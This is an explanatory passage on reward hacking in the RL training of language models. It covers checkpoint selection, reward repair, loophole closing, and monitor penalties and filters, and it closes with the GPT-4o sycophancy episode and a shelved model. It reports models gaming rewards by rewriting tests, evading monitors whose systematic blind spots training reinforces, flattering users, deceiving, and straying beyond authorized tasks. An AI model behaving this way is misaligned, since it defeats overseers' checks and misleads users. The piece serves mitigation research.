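| Training tasks | Coding tasks from Anthropic's own training | Contest problems with three loopholes | Varied coding tasks with many loopholes |
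| Broader misalignment | Clear and consistent | Lower and inconsistent | Almost none |

One possible explanation is that documents about reward hacking present many tricks as a single trait. A model that starts to hack might also adopt other behaviour it associates with that trait. Models that discover tricks one at a time may learn only the tricks themselves. The choice of model could matter too, although Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. The three studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

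They also provide little evidence of exactly when a checkpoint becomes unsafe. For all but one of its runs, the UK AI Security Institute tested a checkpoint it had hand-picked from right after hacking peaked. This is a sensible place to look for misalignment, but testing one checkpoint doesn't show how early misalignment appears. A team considering a checkpoint from after hacking began should run broader safety tests on it, and on an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

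One of the institute's runs with Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped. A model like this may still return to hacking quickly, as the model trained by Beigi and colleagues did. A team looking for the last checkpoint before onset should therefore choose one from before the first onset, even if the hack rate later fell.

### Repairing the reward and resuming

Going back to an early checkpoint is enough only if training ends there. In the invented run, the step-250 checkpoint hacks in 0.1% of rollouts. If the team resumes training from it with the same reward, the hack rate will return to about 20% after another 150 steps.

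Verma's search agent shows what a repair can involve. The original reward added points for good search behaviour to points for the answer, so a wrong answer could still earn a good score. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit somewhere else. The new reward makes the extra points depend on the answer:

reward = F + F·σ(F) × B.

Here F measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 1. B is the total for search behaviour, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^−F). The multiplier F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, so good search behaviour gets no reward. The multiplier is 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when the answer is perfect.

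Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but the repair doesn't protect against exploits of F itself. It also needs a model that is right at least some of the time. If nearly every answer is wrong, the multiplier is almost always zero and the model can't learn the search behaviour. The evidence comes from a single agent, so the repair could work less well with other agents.

For coding tasks, a team can often close loopholes in the environment itself. Reflection AI tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, so changes the model made in its own workspace couldn't affect the tests. It also removed later versions of the project that could reveal the solution. During training, it looked for nearly identical patches with different grades, which can indicate a faulty test.

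After the repair, the team has to choose which checkpoint to resume from. Continuing from the latest one saves compute, but that model already hacks and may have picked up other bad habits. If the team in the invented run notices the exploit at step 400 and goes back to step 250, it loses 150 steps, or 30% of the planned run. That is a large loss, but the team knows its size in advance, while the effects of continuing from a model that hacks are much harder to predict.

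### Penalizing or filtering flagged rollouts

A team that can't close a loophole can keep training with a monitor that flags likely hacks. The team can then subtract reward from the flagged rollouts (a penalty) or leave them out of the update (a filter).

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors on Qwen3-4B. In their coding environment, a program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, and each flag costs 3 points. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed, d the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and f the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. A successful hack then earns 3.5 − 3d on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f. Honest attempts pay better when

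d > 1 − s + f.

If the model solves 35% of the problems and the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt earns 1.25. With the monitor wrongly flagging 10% of honest attempts, it has to catch more than 75% of hacks for honest attempts to earn more. If the model can solve only 5% of the problems, the monitor would have to catch more than 105% of hacks, which is impossible. This helps explain why including easier problems reduced hacking in these experiments.

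Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests. The researchers tried penalties from two monitors and ran each setting with ten seeds. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors make systematic errors, and training can reinforce whichever hacks they miss.

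A probe trained on the exploit itself worked much better. The researchers trained it on outputs from three runs without a monitor, then repeated those runs with the probe's penalty, and none ended in hacking. The penalty also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, although the probe's scores became less reliable. A team that has already had a run end in hacking could train a detector for that exploit on its saved rollouts, then use it when resuming from a clean checkpoint, but this wouldn't protect against exploits the team hadn't seen.

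In the group's earlier experiments, with three seeds per setting, hacking rose to 0.9% under filtering even when a perfect monitor removed every hack from the updates. The filter kept correct solutions that also rewrote the test function, so training continued to reinforce part of the exploit. A filter that removes many honest rollouts also leaves fewer examples in each update, which gives any missed hack more influence. Penalties controlled hacking better than filters did, but they harmed coding skill more when the monitor was inaccurate.

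Reflection AI used a method between the two. A judge examined submissions that passed the tests, and any it classified as a successful hack received zero reward, no more than a failed attempt would. Those rollouts stayed in the update.

A monitor that affects the reward is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep, because its flag rate can fall either because the model hacks less or because the monitor misses more hacks. The team therefore needs a separate measure, such as held-out tests or a second monitor that isn't used in training.

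### Two release decisions

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. Wong and colleagues list this sycophancy among recent examples of reward hacking in leading models. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

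The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial had gone well. The trial had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both depended on whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026). It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, but these problems don't establish that it had learned to exploit a training reward.
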